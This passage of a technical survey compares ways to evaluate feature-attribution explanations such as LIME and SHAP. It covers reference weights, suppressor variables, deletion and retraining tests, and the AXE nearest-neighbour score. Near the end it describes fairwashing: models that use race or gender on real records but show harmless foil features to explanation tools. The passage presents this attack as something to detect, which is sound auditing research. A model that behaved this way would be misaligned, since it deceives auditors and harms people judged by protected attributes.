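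The same mismatch affects a broader study by Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), *Through the looking glass*. They trained 35 transparent models on 14 tabular datasets. The models were decision trees, linear and logistic regressions, and naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. The reference set for a decision tree was the features on the decision path; for a regression, those with the largest weights; and for naive Bayes, those whose likelihoods differed most between the classes. For each explanation method, they averaged five explanations and took the features with the largest attributions. They measured precision, the share of those features that belong to the reference set, and recall, the share of the reference set that appears among those features.

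SHAP's precision on trees was at least 0.92 for every dataset. On linear regressions it ranged from 0.08 to 1.00, with the lowest score on a dataset of student results where LIME scored 1.00. Velmurugan and colleagues say SHAP's values do not fully match a reference made of weights because SHAP compares with the average. On naive Bayes models, LIME's precision was 0.06 for COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, compared with 0.82 for SHAP. The researchers attribute LIME's low score to curved relationships that its linear model cannot represent.

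Recall was often very low, partly because of how the study chose the features. A tree's reference set contains every feature on the path, but the explanation's set contains only features whose attributions come close to the largest one. If a path has 16 features and the explanation's set has one, recall cannot exceed about 0.06, which is what SHAP scored on the tree for bike rentals. The study also included two methods that were not designed to produce attributions. LINDA-BN draws a network of probabilistic dependencies around the input, and ACV looks for small sets of features that are probably enough to determine the prediction. Unsurprisingly, both were generally less precise than LIME and SHAP.

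### A separate reference for each input

The obvious repair is to calculate contributions for each person. A probability from a logistic regression doesn't split into a sum over features, but its log odds do. If p is the probability of approval, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ

so feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ. For naive Bayes the contribution is the logarithm of a ratio, the likelihood of the feature's value in one class divided by its likelihood in the other. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, used these as references on 20 datasets. In their small example, a model has weights of 0.422 on both of its features. For the input (1, 0), the first feature contributes 0.422 and the second contributes 0. They had trained the model on the logical AND, for which the right answer here is 0, and the model gives 1 a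 probability of 0.75. The contributions are still the correct reference, since they describe the model's calculation and not the task.

The researchers compared LIME and SHAP with permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other people and averages the change in the output. All three methods explained the log odds, the same quantity as the reference. For logistic regression, the average rank correlations were 0.497 for LIME, 0.396 for SHAP and 0.55 for permutation importance. For naive Bayes, they were 0.552, 0.401 and 0.629. When the researchers measured similarity by distance or angle instead of rank, LIME did best. SHAP's correlation for logistic regression was 0.898 on one dataset and −0.301 on another.

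Rescaling the features before training also changed the winner for logistic regression, although it barely affected how well the models predicted:

| Scaling | LIME | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised, zero is the average | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Min-max, zero is the minimum | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Robust, zero is the median | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |

For naive Bayes, every average changed by less than 0.1. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues do not settle why only one model class was affected. A likely reason is that rescaling changes the reference itself. The contribution wᵢxᵢ measures a feature from zero, and each scaling puts zero somewhere else, so equivalent models give the same applicant different references. Rescaling doesn't affect the naive Bayes reference because it changes both likelihoods by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

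This can't fully explain the poor scores. With standardised features the average is zero, so wᵢxᵢ and SHAP's wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) are equal, and exact SHAP values should correlate almost perfectly with the reference. SHAP did reach 0.833 on breast cancer data and 0.856 on diabetes data, where the features are numerical. But the study standardised only the numerical features, and it coded categories as columns of zeros and ones. If an applicant isn't self-employed, the "self-employed" column is 0 and its reference contribution is 0, whereas SHAP assigns it a nonzero contribution because the applicant differs from the average. This mismatch probably accounts for some of the poor scores.

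### Additive models and interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer went beyond linear formulas to any model that adds up separate parts, F(x) = f₁ + f₂ + …, where each part may be a complicated function of a few features. Each part's value is its contribution to the output. They generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, and also trained additive models on real data, using either smooth curves or small neural networks as the parts.

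A part with two features is difficult to compare with an explanation. If a model computes savings + income × debt, and an applicant has savings of 3, an income of 4 and a debt of 2, the contributions are 3 and 8. The 8 belongs to income and debt jointly, but LIME and SHAP give each of them a separate number. Carmichael and Scheirer's matching algorithm adds those two numbers and compares the total with 8. This is fair to the methods, but an explanation that gave income 100 and debt −92 would also get a perfect score. If a single part contains every feature, the comparison checks only the overall total and is uninformative about individual features. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that most deep networks are like this. They also report a second score for how much the algorithm had to merge.

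The error measure was cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. On the real tabular datasets, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On small images of handwritten digits, SHAP's error was 0.049. On the random formulas, every method's error grew with the number of features and interactions.

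SHAP does well here largely because of how the reference is defined, as gradients did in OpenXAI. For an additive model, exact SHAP values that fill in missing features from the whole dataset add up, within each part, to that part's value minus its average. The test adds the average back and recovers the reference, so it measures how well the software approximates SHAP's own definition. LIME is at a disadvantage because the test multiplies the slope of its linear model by the feature's value. If one part is x² and the input is 3, the contribution is 9, but a linear model that fits the curve perfectly at that point has a slope of 6, so the test gets 18.

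This study includes the same home-equity dataset on which SHAP scored close to random in OpenXAI. The two benchmarks use different models, but most of the reversal in SHAP's results comes from the different references they score explanations against. A reader who saw only one of the benchmarks would misjudge SHAP.

Some of the failures were serious. In the 2021 version, Carmichael and Scheirer looked at a neural network that predicted Boston house prices from features including a measure of the proportion of Black residents. SHAP traced that feature's effect reasonably accurately, but LIME recovered only its average contribution. MAPLE, which uses a forest of trees to choose the data for a local linear model, missed the effect altogether, so anyone using it to audit the network would have concluded that the network ignored race.

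### References from similar cases

These benchmarks date from 2021 to 2023 and mostly take their references from formulas. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (2025), Islam, Weber and colleagues used case-based reasoning to predict flight take-off delays. This method predicts a new case from similar past ones, much as a nearest-neighbour model does. Because the original records were sensitive, they generated artificial data with similar behaviour and trained a new model on it.

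Similar cases alone don't say how much each feature contributed, so the method needs an extra step. It multiplies each feature value xⱼ by a weight ωⱼ, then scales all the products by the same factor

γ = ŷ / (x₁ω₁ + … + xₘωₘ)

so that they sum to the prediction ŷ. Suppose the products are 2 and 0.5 and the predicted delay is 10 minutes. Then γ is 4, and the features get 8 minutes and 2 minutes.

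The result has the same units and format as a SHAP explanation, which is useful for regression. But the scaling would make any set of weights add up to the right total, so the total doesn't show that the split is right. The model that SHAP explained in this study was also an ensemble of trees, and a scaled weighted sum can't literally describe how such an ensemble computes its predictions. Islam and colleagues therefore checked the reference separately by deleting features and observing the effect on predictions. They report that SHAP performed well, but with a reference of this kind, that is better evidence that the two methods agree than that SHAP is faithful to the model.

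### The objection to fixed references

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, raise two objections to using a model's coefficients as the reference for explanations. First, the coefficients are the same for every input. A local explanation should show why a particular applicant was refused, but a benchmark like OpenXAI rewards a method for giving all applicants the same explanation. Second, the agreement scores can stay the same when the model changes. Any explanation that makes both features positive and ranks the first higher gets full marks whether the model's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98.

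Computing contributions separately for each input addresses the first point. In the loan example, the reference is then 2 and 0 for one applicant and different for the next. A fixed reference is still right for asking how one more unit of debt would change a linear score, because that change is the same for every applicant.

They do not answer the second point, because it concerns the scores. Take an explanation that gives the two features 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose the correct contributions are the pairs below. (For a linear model these equal the weights if both features have the value 1 and the comparison is with zero.)

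| Correct contributions | Rank and sign agreement | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.14 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1 | 0.162 | 0.55 |
| 0.99, 0.98 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.70 |
| 0.02, 0.01 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.70 |

Cosine distance distinguishes the second model but ranks the last one as the best match, even though its contributions are at least thirty times too small. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two pairs, detects this mismatch. It is only meaningful if the explanation and the reference use the same units, and LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values have different units unless converted.

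Using feature contributions as the correct answer again requires choosing a baseline. For a linear model, exact SHAP values are correct by definition if contributions are measured from the average, while measuring from zero favours gradient × input. Benchmark designers can justify either choice by stating what question the explanation is meant to answer, but they can't then claim that the winning method is the most faithful in general. Rawal and colleagues prefer to avoid using a reference explanation, and propose a score called AXE that measures how well the features named in an explanation predict the model's output.

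### Suppressor variables

People can disagree about which features are important even when they know a model's exact formula. Suppose the class y is +1 or −1, and a model receives two features, x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, where n is noise independent of the class. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly. It gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, although x₂ on its own carries no information about the class. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to cancel the noise in x₁. A patch of background in a photograph can also be a suppressor, because the model can use it to estimate how bright the room was and correct the object's brightness accordingly.

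If y = 1 and n = 5, the features are 6 and 5. Both average zero, so the contributions are +6 and −5. The −5 accurately describes the model, because replacing x₂ with its average would change the output from 1 to 6. Adding x₂ to a model that uses only x₁ also raises its accuracy from about 63% to 100% if the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. But x₂ is not linked to the disease, so a doctor who read the −5 as a sign of a link would be wrong.

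In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with what the model predicts. By that rule, giving x₂ any importance is a false positive. They cite an earlier proof by Wilming and colleagues, for a linear example with two variables, that many popular methods can give suppressors arbitrarily high importance. In the example above, making n larger is enough to do this. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, though, the attribution is right, since the model does use x₂. Their definition concerns the model, while the *XAI-TRIS* rule concerns the world the data came from.

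XAI-TRIS tests this with images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each contains shapes made of four blocks, like the pieces in Tetris, on a noisy background, and the pixels of the shapes are the reference. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, the model has to tell a T shape near one corner from an L shape near the opposite one.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes, but they scale the background instead of being added to it.
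- In the third task, the shapes appear at random places and rotations.
- In the fourth, both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

The backgrounds were pure noise, smoothed noise or real photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so background pixels near a shape can act as suppressors. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a plain neural network and a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, using 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. They used the linear model only for the linear task. They kept settings at which the models classified at least about 80% of test images correctly. They then compared 16 explanation methods with four procedures that ignore the model: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself.

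Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than the random and edge-detection baselines. This is damaging for anyone who uses a heat-map to locate the relevant object, since an edge detector needs very little computation and would produce the same picture whatever the model had learned. It is weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models, because the reference comes from how the researchers built the images. A network that subtracts nearby background uses pixels outside the shape, and a faithful heat-map would highlight those pixels and score lower for it. Clark and colleagues do allow for a network that uses only part of a shape, since one of their scores, the share of all importance that falls inside the shapes, doesn't penalise missing pixels.

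OpenXAI's own artificial data avoid the problem by making all features independent within well-separated clusters. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate model must then follow the reference. But this independence also rules out suppressors, which occur in real data and cause trouble for explanations.

### From transparent models to neural networks

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues describe their test as a sanity check. A method that fails on a simple model is very unlikely to succeed on a complex one, so developers can reject it before running a study with people. Carmichael and Scheirer say that their test can expose poor methods but can't prove that a method is faithful for all models. Rejecting a method that fails is sound as long as the reference and the method measure the same thing. They did not for SHAP in OpenXAI, so its near-random score there was not a good reason to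 reject it.

Success is harder to generalise to complex models, partly because simple models suit some methods. LIME explains predictions by fitting a linear model, so with a linear regression it only has to recover another linear model. Velmurugan and colleagues found that LIME performed best on linear regression. For SHAP, they used versions that read a tree's structure or a regression's weights directly. A high score for one of these versions is little evidence of how well the sampling version, which an analyst would have to use on a neural network, would perform.

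A method's score can also be misleadingly good if it leaves out the models the method cannot explain. LIME produced explanations for only 39% of Carmichael and Scheirer's random formulas, against 91% for SHAP, mostly because LIME tried altered inputs where the formula was undefined. LIME's average error seemed to improve as the number of features grew only because the larger formulas it could explain were the simpler ones.

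Interactions are probably the biggest obstacle, since errors grew with them even in formulas much simpler than a typical network. One way to narrow the gap is to test on the largest models that still have exact answers. Polynomial-time methods can compute exact SHAP values for tree ensembles with numerical outputs, so researchers can check sampled SHAP values against them even on models too complex for a person to follow. This tests the approximation, but it can't show that SHAP values are the right quantity to compute.

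A transparent model can be harder to explain accurately than one built from neural networks. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, LIME's error on the home-equity data was 0.949 for the model made of smooth curves and 0.193 for the one made of small neural networks, although both combined the same features in the same groups. LIME's error was also higher for the smooth-curve model on the two other tabular datasets. Clark and colleagues found that explanations of different architectures trained on the same task could differ greatly. With only the shapes as a reference, they couldn't tell how much of that difference came from the networks and how much from the explanation methods.

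## Removing or changing inputs to test an explanation

Nobody can write out the correct explanation of a large neural network's prediction, so for such models the usual test is to change the input and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If an explanation ranks income as the main reason for a loan decision, hiding the applicant's income should change the output a lot, while hiding a low-ranked feature should change it very little.

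A deletion test goes as follows:

1. Rank the features from most to least important according to the explanation.
2. Remove the top feature, usually by replacing it with something meant to carry no information, such as an average value, a black pixel or a placeholder word.
3. Run the model again and record how far its output has fallen. For a classifier, this is normally the probability of the label it first gave.
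4. Remove the next feature as well, and continue until none are left. Then average the falls.

For a model f and an input x with N features, the result is

AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without its first i features)]

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", because a graph of the output slopes downwards as features disappear and the score measures the area above it. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers, uses simpler versions for an explanation that just picks out a set of words R:

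comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. When an explanation scores every word, ERASER calculates each measure for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and averages the results. It also reports scores for random rankings, which readers need for comparison because the numbers mean little alone. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, against 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. Attention weights did worse than LIME on this deletion test even though they were more plausible, meaning that they better matched the words people had marked as evidence.

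### Small changes instead of removal

Other tests nudge the features without removing them. Agarwal and colleagues include two in OpenXAI, the benchmark that used logistic regression coefficients as its reference. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is

PGI = E|f(x) − f(x′)|

where x′ is the input with a little random noise added to the k most important features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds the noise to all the others instead. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU, and the benchmark summarises both over every value of k.

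On the home-equity data, gradients had a PGI of 0.076, SHAP 0.045 and random rankings 0.039. A small change to a feature moves a linear model's score by the feature's weight times the change, so PGI favours rankings by weight, just as the coefficient reference did. These results therefore don't independently support the benchmark's other finding, that SHAP is barely better than guessing. Rawal and colleagues argue more generally that, as the noise shrinks, the results of such tests come to depend only on the gradient.

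Removing inputs and adding noise to them can rank the inputs differently, even for the lender's linear model, which gives income a weight of 2 and debt a weight of −3. For the same applicant as before, replacing income with its average lowers the score by 2, while replacing debt changes nothing because it was already average. Income therefore ranks first, as it does with SHAP. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the score by about 0.16 on average when added to income and 0.24 when added to debt, so debt ranks first, as it does when inputs are ranked by the size of their coefficients.

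A test called infidelity also uses the sizes of the attributions, not just their order. As Shanklin and colleagues set it out, it draws a random change I, uses the attributions φ to predict the effect, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The lender's weights, 2 and −3, get a perfect score of 0. SHAP's values, 2 and 0, get a worse score because, read this way, they predict that changing the debt has no effect.

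### Why raw scores don't compare between models

Suppose an explanation of model A has an AOPC of 0.30 and an explanation of model B has 0.45. B seems to have the better explanation. But if every possible ordering of A's features scores between 0.10 and 0.35, then 0.30 is close to the best anyone could do. If B's orderings range from 0.20 to 0.80, 0.45 is mediocre. Rescaling each score to its range,

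(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

gives A 0.80 and B about 0.42, which reverses the order.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* that such differences arise even in tiny models. Each of the four models below takes yes/no features a, b, c and d and outputs 1 when all four features are present.

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.75 |
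| 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 (a or b) + 0.3 (c or d) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 (a and b) + 0.3 (c and d) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For the first model, removing the features in the correct order, d, b, a, c, produces falls of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The correct order for the second model averages 0.90, which is higher only because that model depends mostly on one feature. Interactions between features also affect the score. The worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores higher than the best possible ranking for the "or" model, because an "and" breaks when either half is removed and an "or" breaks only when both are.

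Edin and colleagues then tested twelve language models built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are small by current standards. The models classified reviews and news stories or judged whether one sentence follows from another. On very short reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model.

Edin and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, to measure how much rescaling changed the rankings. When they ranked models by comprehensiveness, the correlation between the raw and rescaled orders ranged from 0.93 on one set of film reviews down to 0.25 on news stories. For sufficiency it ranged from 1.0 down to 0.43. Rankings of explanation methods changed much less, with correlations of at least 0.81. So a developer can probably use raw scores to choose between LIME and SHAP for one model, but not to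 choose between models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw scores across models.

Finding the range takes a lot of computation. An ordinary AOPC takes N runs of the model, but N features have N! orderings, or about 479 million for 12 words. The output depends only on which words are missing, so running the model once on each of the 4,096 subsets would be enough. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues build up orderings one word at a time and keep only the B most promising, which takes about B × N² runs. Setting B to 5 was usually enough, and a 100-word text then took about a minute on one high-end graphics chip. Texts of 512 tokens (word pieces) took about ten minutes each, so a thousand would take a week. The news models needed B = 1,000, possibly because the output changed only when several words were removed together. If the search misses the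 true extremes, the range is too narrow and the rescaled scores are wrong.

Some models remain harder to explain than others after rescaling. On longer reviews, the best method had a rescaled comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions built into the explanation methods, such as features acting independently, but they haven't tested this. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also still conflict after rescaling. In the "or" model, the best ranking for comprehensiveness puts a and b first, while the best for sufficiency starts with one feature from each pair, so no ranking gets the maximum score on both.

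Some tests for language models remove more text when an explanation method gives high scores to many words, so comparisons between methods can need a correction. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts for the amount of information expected to be lost under each method.

### Inputs the model has never seen

If blacking out half the pixels in a photograph changes a model's output, that could be because the pixels mattered or because the model wasn't trained on anything like the altered picture. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on intact photographs, but only 0.5% of the time when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network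 trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

The errors also tend to go in one direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain-scan classifier that switched from "tumour" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. A deletion test would have counted those parts as important. Sridhar et al. measure this "missingness bias" by how much the mix of predicted labels shifts between intact and altered inputs.

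Model classes react differently to unusual inputs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that permutation importance for a linear model with standardised features is the square of the coefficient. For random forests and neural networks, swapping in values from other records exaggerated the importance of correlated features, because it created combinations that rarely occur and forced the models to extrapolate. The forests' errors were more consistent in direction than the networks'. But in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), which restricts the swaps to avoid such combinations, the forest's importance scores for Boston house prices were much less distorted than those of the other models. There is therefore no standard correction to apply to each model class.

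The choice of what replaces a removed input also affects the results. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a study of image explanations, scores every method with two ways of altering pixels because earlier work had found the results sensitive to such settings.

### Retraining and its successors

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, they deleted the pixels it ranked most important from every training and test image, trained new networks from scratch, and measured accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicated a better method. In a toy problem with 4 informative features out of 16, the worst possible ranking looked good without retraining, because accuracy dropped quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone, showing that the ranking was bad.

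On real photographs, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings, and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better. The experiment trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, so repeating it would take more computing power than most people have.

ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one that made the prediction, and the retrained network may learn to use a feature that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that models which select their features need special handling. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed.

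The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If the removed pixels form a bird's outline, a retrained network can recognise the bird from it. ROAD, a 2022 successor to ROAR, skips the retraining and fills in the missing pixels with estimates from their neighbours plus some noise. *H-Sets* (2026), which proposes an explanation method for image classifiers, uses ROAD for evaluation because ROAR requires too much computation and plain deletion leaves artefacts.

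But both tests reward blurry explanations. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed heat-maps without using the model or the image. This can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. The reason seems to be that deleting a compact region lowers accuracy more than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks had 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was deleted, but 28% after one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Neither deletion depended on the model, so a method can rank higher just by highlighting compact regions.

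In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) retrain the model only once, by fine-tuning it on inputs with random parts removed. Because the removal is random, the pattern of missing parts doesn't reveal the label, and every explanation method is tested on the same model. The test then deletes a random sample of the features an explanation names, but never a larger share of the input than was removed in fine-tuning. With a limit of 10% on a 1,000-pixel image, if an explanation names 400 pixels, the test deletes at most 100 of them at a time. To check the metric, they degraded a decent explanation method by increasing amounts and tested whether the scores ranked the versions in the known order. F-Fidelity did this better than earlier metrics on images, text and time series. Plain deletion sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the reference.

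Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the model itself. If z is the list of raw scores for the m labels, they replace it with Wz + b, and choose W and b so that predictions on altered inputs match those on the intact ones. With two labels, this requires fitting six numbers. The method also works when the model is available only through an online service, provided the service returns the raw scores. They tested it on an image network, the language model Llama-3.1-8B and the tree ensemble XGBoost, and report that it consistently reduced the bias and often matched or beat retraining.

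The evidence that the correction also improves explanations is weaker. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency scores after the correction, but these are raw scores from two different models, the original and the corrected one. The fitting also pushes the corrected model to keep its original label when features are missing, which tends to improve sufficiency regardless of which features the explanation names.

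Another option is to replace the missing content with something realistic. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the video instead of retraining the detector, and deletes the same number of items at random as a control. This doesn't remove the problem, because the result now depends on what the generating model puts in the gap.

### Removal in a linear model, a tree and a nearest-neighbour vote

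Deletion tests work well for a linear score. If a feature has weight w and value x, replacing x with b lowers the score by w(x − b), regardless of which other features have already been replaced. Removing features in order of these contributions, from largest to smallest, therefore gives the highest possible AOPC. Unrealistic inputs don't cause problems, because the same formula applies to every input. But the test must use the same b as the explanation, and it must measure the change in the score. Replacing the applicant's income with the average lowers the score from 3 to 1, but the lender still approves, so a test based on the decision would show no change.

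In a decision tree, deleting the feature that decided the case can leave the output unchanged. Suppose a tree first checks whether an applicant has a job and approves those who do, then approves anyone else who has a guarantor. An applicant with both is approved at the first check, so "job" is the complete and correct explanation. If we delete the job, the tree checks for a guarantor and still approves the applicant. The explanation therefore gets a comprehensiveness score of 0, the worst a correct explanation could get here, even though its sufficiency score is perfect.

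Thresholds make noise tests unreliable for a similar reason. Rawal and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is above 0, and an input where x₁ = 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves x₁ across the threshold about three times in 100,000, so PGI scores x₁ almost the same as a feature the model never uses. With a standard deviation of 2, x₁ crosses 16% of the time, but many of the altered inputs no longer resemble the data.

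For a nearest-neighbour classifier, "remove the debt" must be defined before it has any meaning. The lender's five records, written as (income, debt), were approvals at (4, 1) and (5, 2) and refusals at (3, 2), (4, 5) and (4, 6). The classifier approved the applicant at (4, 2) because two of the three nearest records were approvals.

| Meaning of "debt removed" | Nearest three | Decision |
|---|---|---|
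| Set it to 0 | (4, 1), (5, 2), (3, 2) | approve |
| Set it to the records' average, 3.2 | (5, 2), (3, 2), (4, 5) | refuse |
| Leave debt out of the distance | (4, 1), (4, 5), (4, 6) | refuse |
| Try each recorded debt in turn | varies | approve for 3 of 5 |

An explanation that names debt as the main reason fails the test under the first definition of removal and passes under the next two, while the last gives a partial fall. None of these definitions is the correct one, because the classifier has no rule for missing values.

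Retraining doesn't solve the problem, although it takes almost no computation here, since training a nearest-neighbour classifier just means storing the records. If the lender gives every record and the applicant the same debt, the differences in debt are all zero, which is the same as leaving debt out of the distance. The resulting classifier refuses the applicant, but it isn't the classifier that approved them. Rawal and colleagues' own score, AXE, uses only real, unaltered records, so it doesn't need to define a missing value.

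## Recovering predictions from the features an explanation names

Rawal and colleagues built AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation) to measure how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output, using a nearest-neighbour vote among real records. The idea is that if income decided a loan application, applicants with similar incomes should mostly have got the same decision.

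AXE needs a table of records, the model's yes/no output for each record, and an explanation of each output. The evaluator chooses n, the number of features to keep, and k, the number of neighbours. Then, for each record:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Drop every other feature from the whole table.
3. Find the k records closest to this one on the remaining features.
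4. Take a vote among them, using the model's outputs and not the true outcomes.
5. Count a success if the vote matches the model's output for this record.

AXE is the share of successes. Each record gets its own nearest-neighbour classifier because explanations of different records can name different features. A single classifier for the whole table would measure how predictable the model is, regardless of the explanations.

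### A worked example

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with an income above 3 and ignores debt. One explanation names income for every applicant, and another names debt. With n = 1 and k = 3, the votes are as follows.

| Applicant (income, debt) | Model's output | Vote by income | Vote by debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | approve | approve, 3–0 | refuse, 2–1 |
| (6, 7) | approve | approve, 3–0 | approve, 2–1 |
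| (4, 6) | approve | approve, 2–1 | approve, 2–1 |
| (7, 3) | approve | approve, 3–0 | refuse, 2–1 |
| (2, 2) | refuse | refuse, 2–1 | approve, 2–1 |
| (1, 1) | refuse | refuse, 2–1 | approve, 2–1 |
| (1, 8) | refuse | refuse, 2–1 | approve, 3–0 |

Naming income recovers all seven outputs, for an AXE of 1, while naming debt recovers two, for an AXE of 0.29. Rawal and colleagues ran a larger version with 20,000 points in four clusters and a model that used one of two features. For a point at the centre of one cluster, naming the feature the model used scored about 1 and naming the other scored about 0.5, for values of k from 1 to 10,000.

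The table leaves each applicant out of the vote on their own prediction, a step missing from the published algorithm. Without this step, a record would usually be its own nearest neighbour at k = 1, and almost any explanation would get a perfect score. Rawal and colleagues' results for k = 1 broadly agree with those for k = 3, 5 and 9, so their experiments presumably avoided this problem.

The value of n is the number of top-ranked features that count. When n equals the total number of features, every explanation uses all of them and gets the same score. An evaluator can avoid choosing one n by calculating AXE for every n, plotting the scores, and reporting the area under the curve, which is larger when the most predictive features come first. A small k makes the vote noisy, and a large k brings in dissimilar records. If k equals the total number of records, the vote always goes to the more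 common output and the explanation has no effect.

When n is 2 or more, the distance combines several features, so their units matter again. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends inspecting the neighbours behind wrong predictions, because they often give clues to a better distance or set of features. By the same reasoning, a low AXE may come from a badly chosen distance rather than a bad explanation.

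AXE also discards much of the information in an attribution. Rawal and colleagues scored four explanations of one diabetes prediction, with n = 4 and k = 5. SHAP got 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. SHAP counted body mass index against diabetes, while LIME and integrated gradients counted it in favour, but this disagreement could not affect the scores. The scores seem to be the share of the five neighbours with the right output. Under a majority vote, SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME would all have recovered the prediction, so this is weak evidence for preferring SHAP.

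### Three principles

Rawal and colleagues set three principles for scoring explanations. Local contextualization means a score shouldn't favour the same explanation for every input, since a model may use different features for different people. Model relativism means it shouldn't favour the same explanation for every model. On-manifold evaluation means it shouldn't depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data. By their analysis, agreement with fixed coefficients fails the first two principles and prediction-gap metrics fail the third.

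A nearest-neighbour vote satisfies these principles because each record has its own neighbours, the neighbours vote with the explained model's outputs, and each neighbour is a real record. It also needs no training, so it can easily switch to different features for the next record. But a small decision tree trained on the same features would satisfy the principles too. Rawal and colleagues chose neighbours because they think an important feature should separate the model's positive predictions from its negative ones.

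Selbæk and Hammer object to measuring explanations with a flexible trained predictor. A more capable predictor can extract more information from the same explanation, so changing the predictor may reverse the ranking of two explanations. AXE avoids training, but the choice of k and of the distance measure may also affect the ranking.

Selbæk and Hammer also describe a nearest-neighbour test in which the explanation cancels out. To predict the output for a new applicant, the test averages the SHAP totals of nearby applicants and adds the model's average output. Each SHAP total is, by definition, the applicant's output minus that average, so the result is the average of the neighbours' outputs. Invented attributions with the same totals would score equally well. In AXE, the explanation does affect the result, because it determines which features are used to calculate the distance.

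### Explanations that hide a protected attribute

A company could use explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair, which researchers call fairwashing. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019. The models in this attack use race or gender to make decisions on real records. On the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, they use one or two harmless "foil" features instead, so the explanation names a foil.

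The experiment covered ten such models on three datasets: German credit records, the COMPAS data on reoffending, and data on communities and crime. Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming one feature, and checked whether the protected attribute scored better than the foils. The table gives results for the six models with one foil. Each cell shows the score for the protected attribute, then for the foil. Higher is better for PGI and AXE, and lower is better for PGU.

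| Data, method attacked | PGI | PGU | AXE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, LIME | 0.032, 0.148 | 0.486, 0.536 | 1.000, 0.680 |
| Credit, SHAP | 0.037, 0 | 0.475, 0.529 | 0.990, 0.690 |
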